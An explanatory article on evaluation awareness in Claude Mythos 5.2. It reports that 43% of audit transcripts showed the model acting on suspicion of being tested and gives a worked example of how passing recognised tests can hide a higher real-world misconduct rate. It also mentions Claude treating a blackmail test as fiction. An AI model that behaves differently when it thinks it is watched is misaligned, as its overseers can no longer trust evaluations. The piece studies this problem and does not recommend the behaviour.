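Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The company says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against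 misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic also looked for unstated suspicion of being tested. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on the LessWrong forum) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

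We can't tell from those figures whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in 10% of the others. Its measured rate of misconduct is 1%, but in real use, if it never suspects a test, the rate is 10%. A model may also behave worse in a test than it would with real people if it treats an implausible dilemma as fiction, as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude did with the blackmail scenario.

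cheema's main objection is that Anthropic published little or no estimate of either the direction or the size of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so the effect matters more than the suspicion itself. If suspicion changed nothing, a model could recognise every test and the scores would still be a fair guide.

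In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model, Anthropic reported that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 below its recent Opus and Mythos models in capability, so the finding may not hold for Mythos 5.2.
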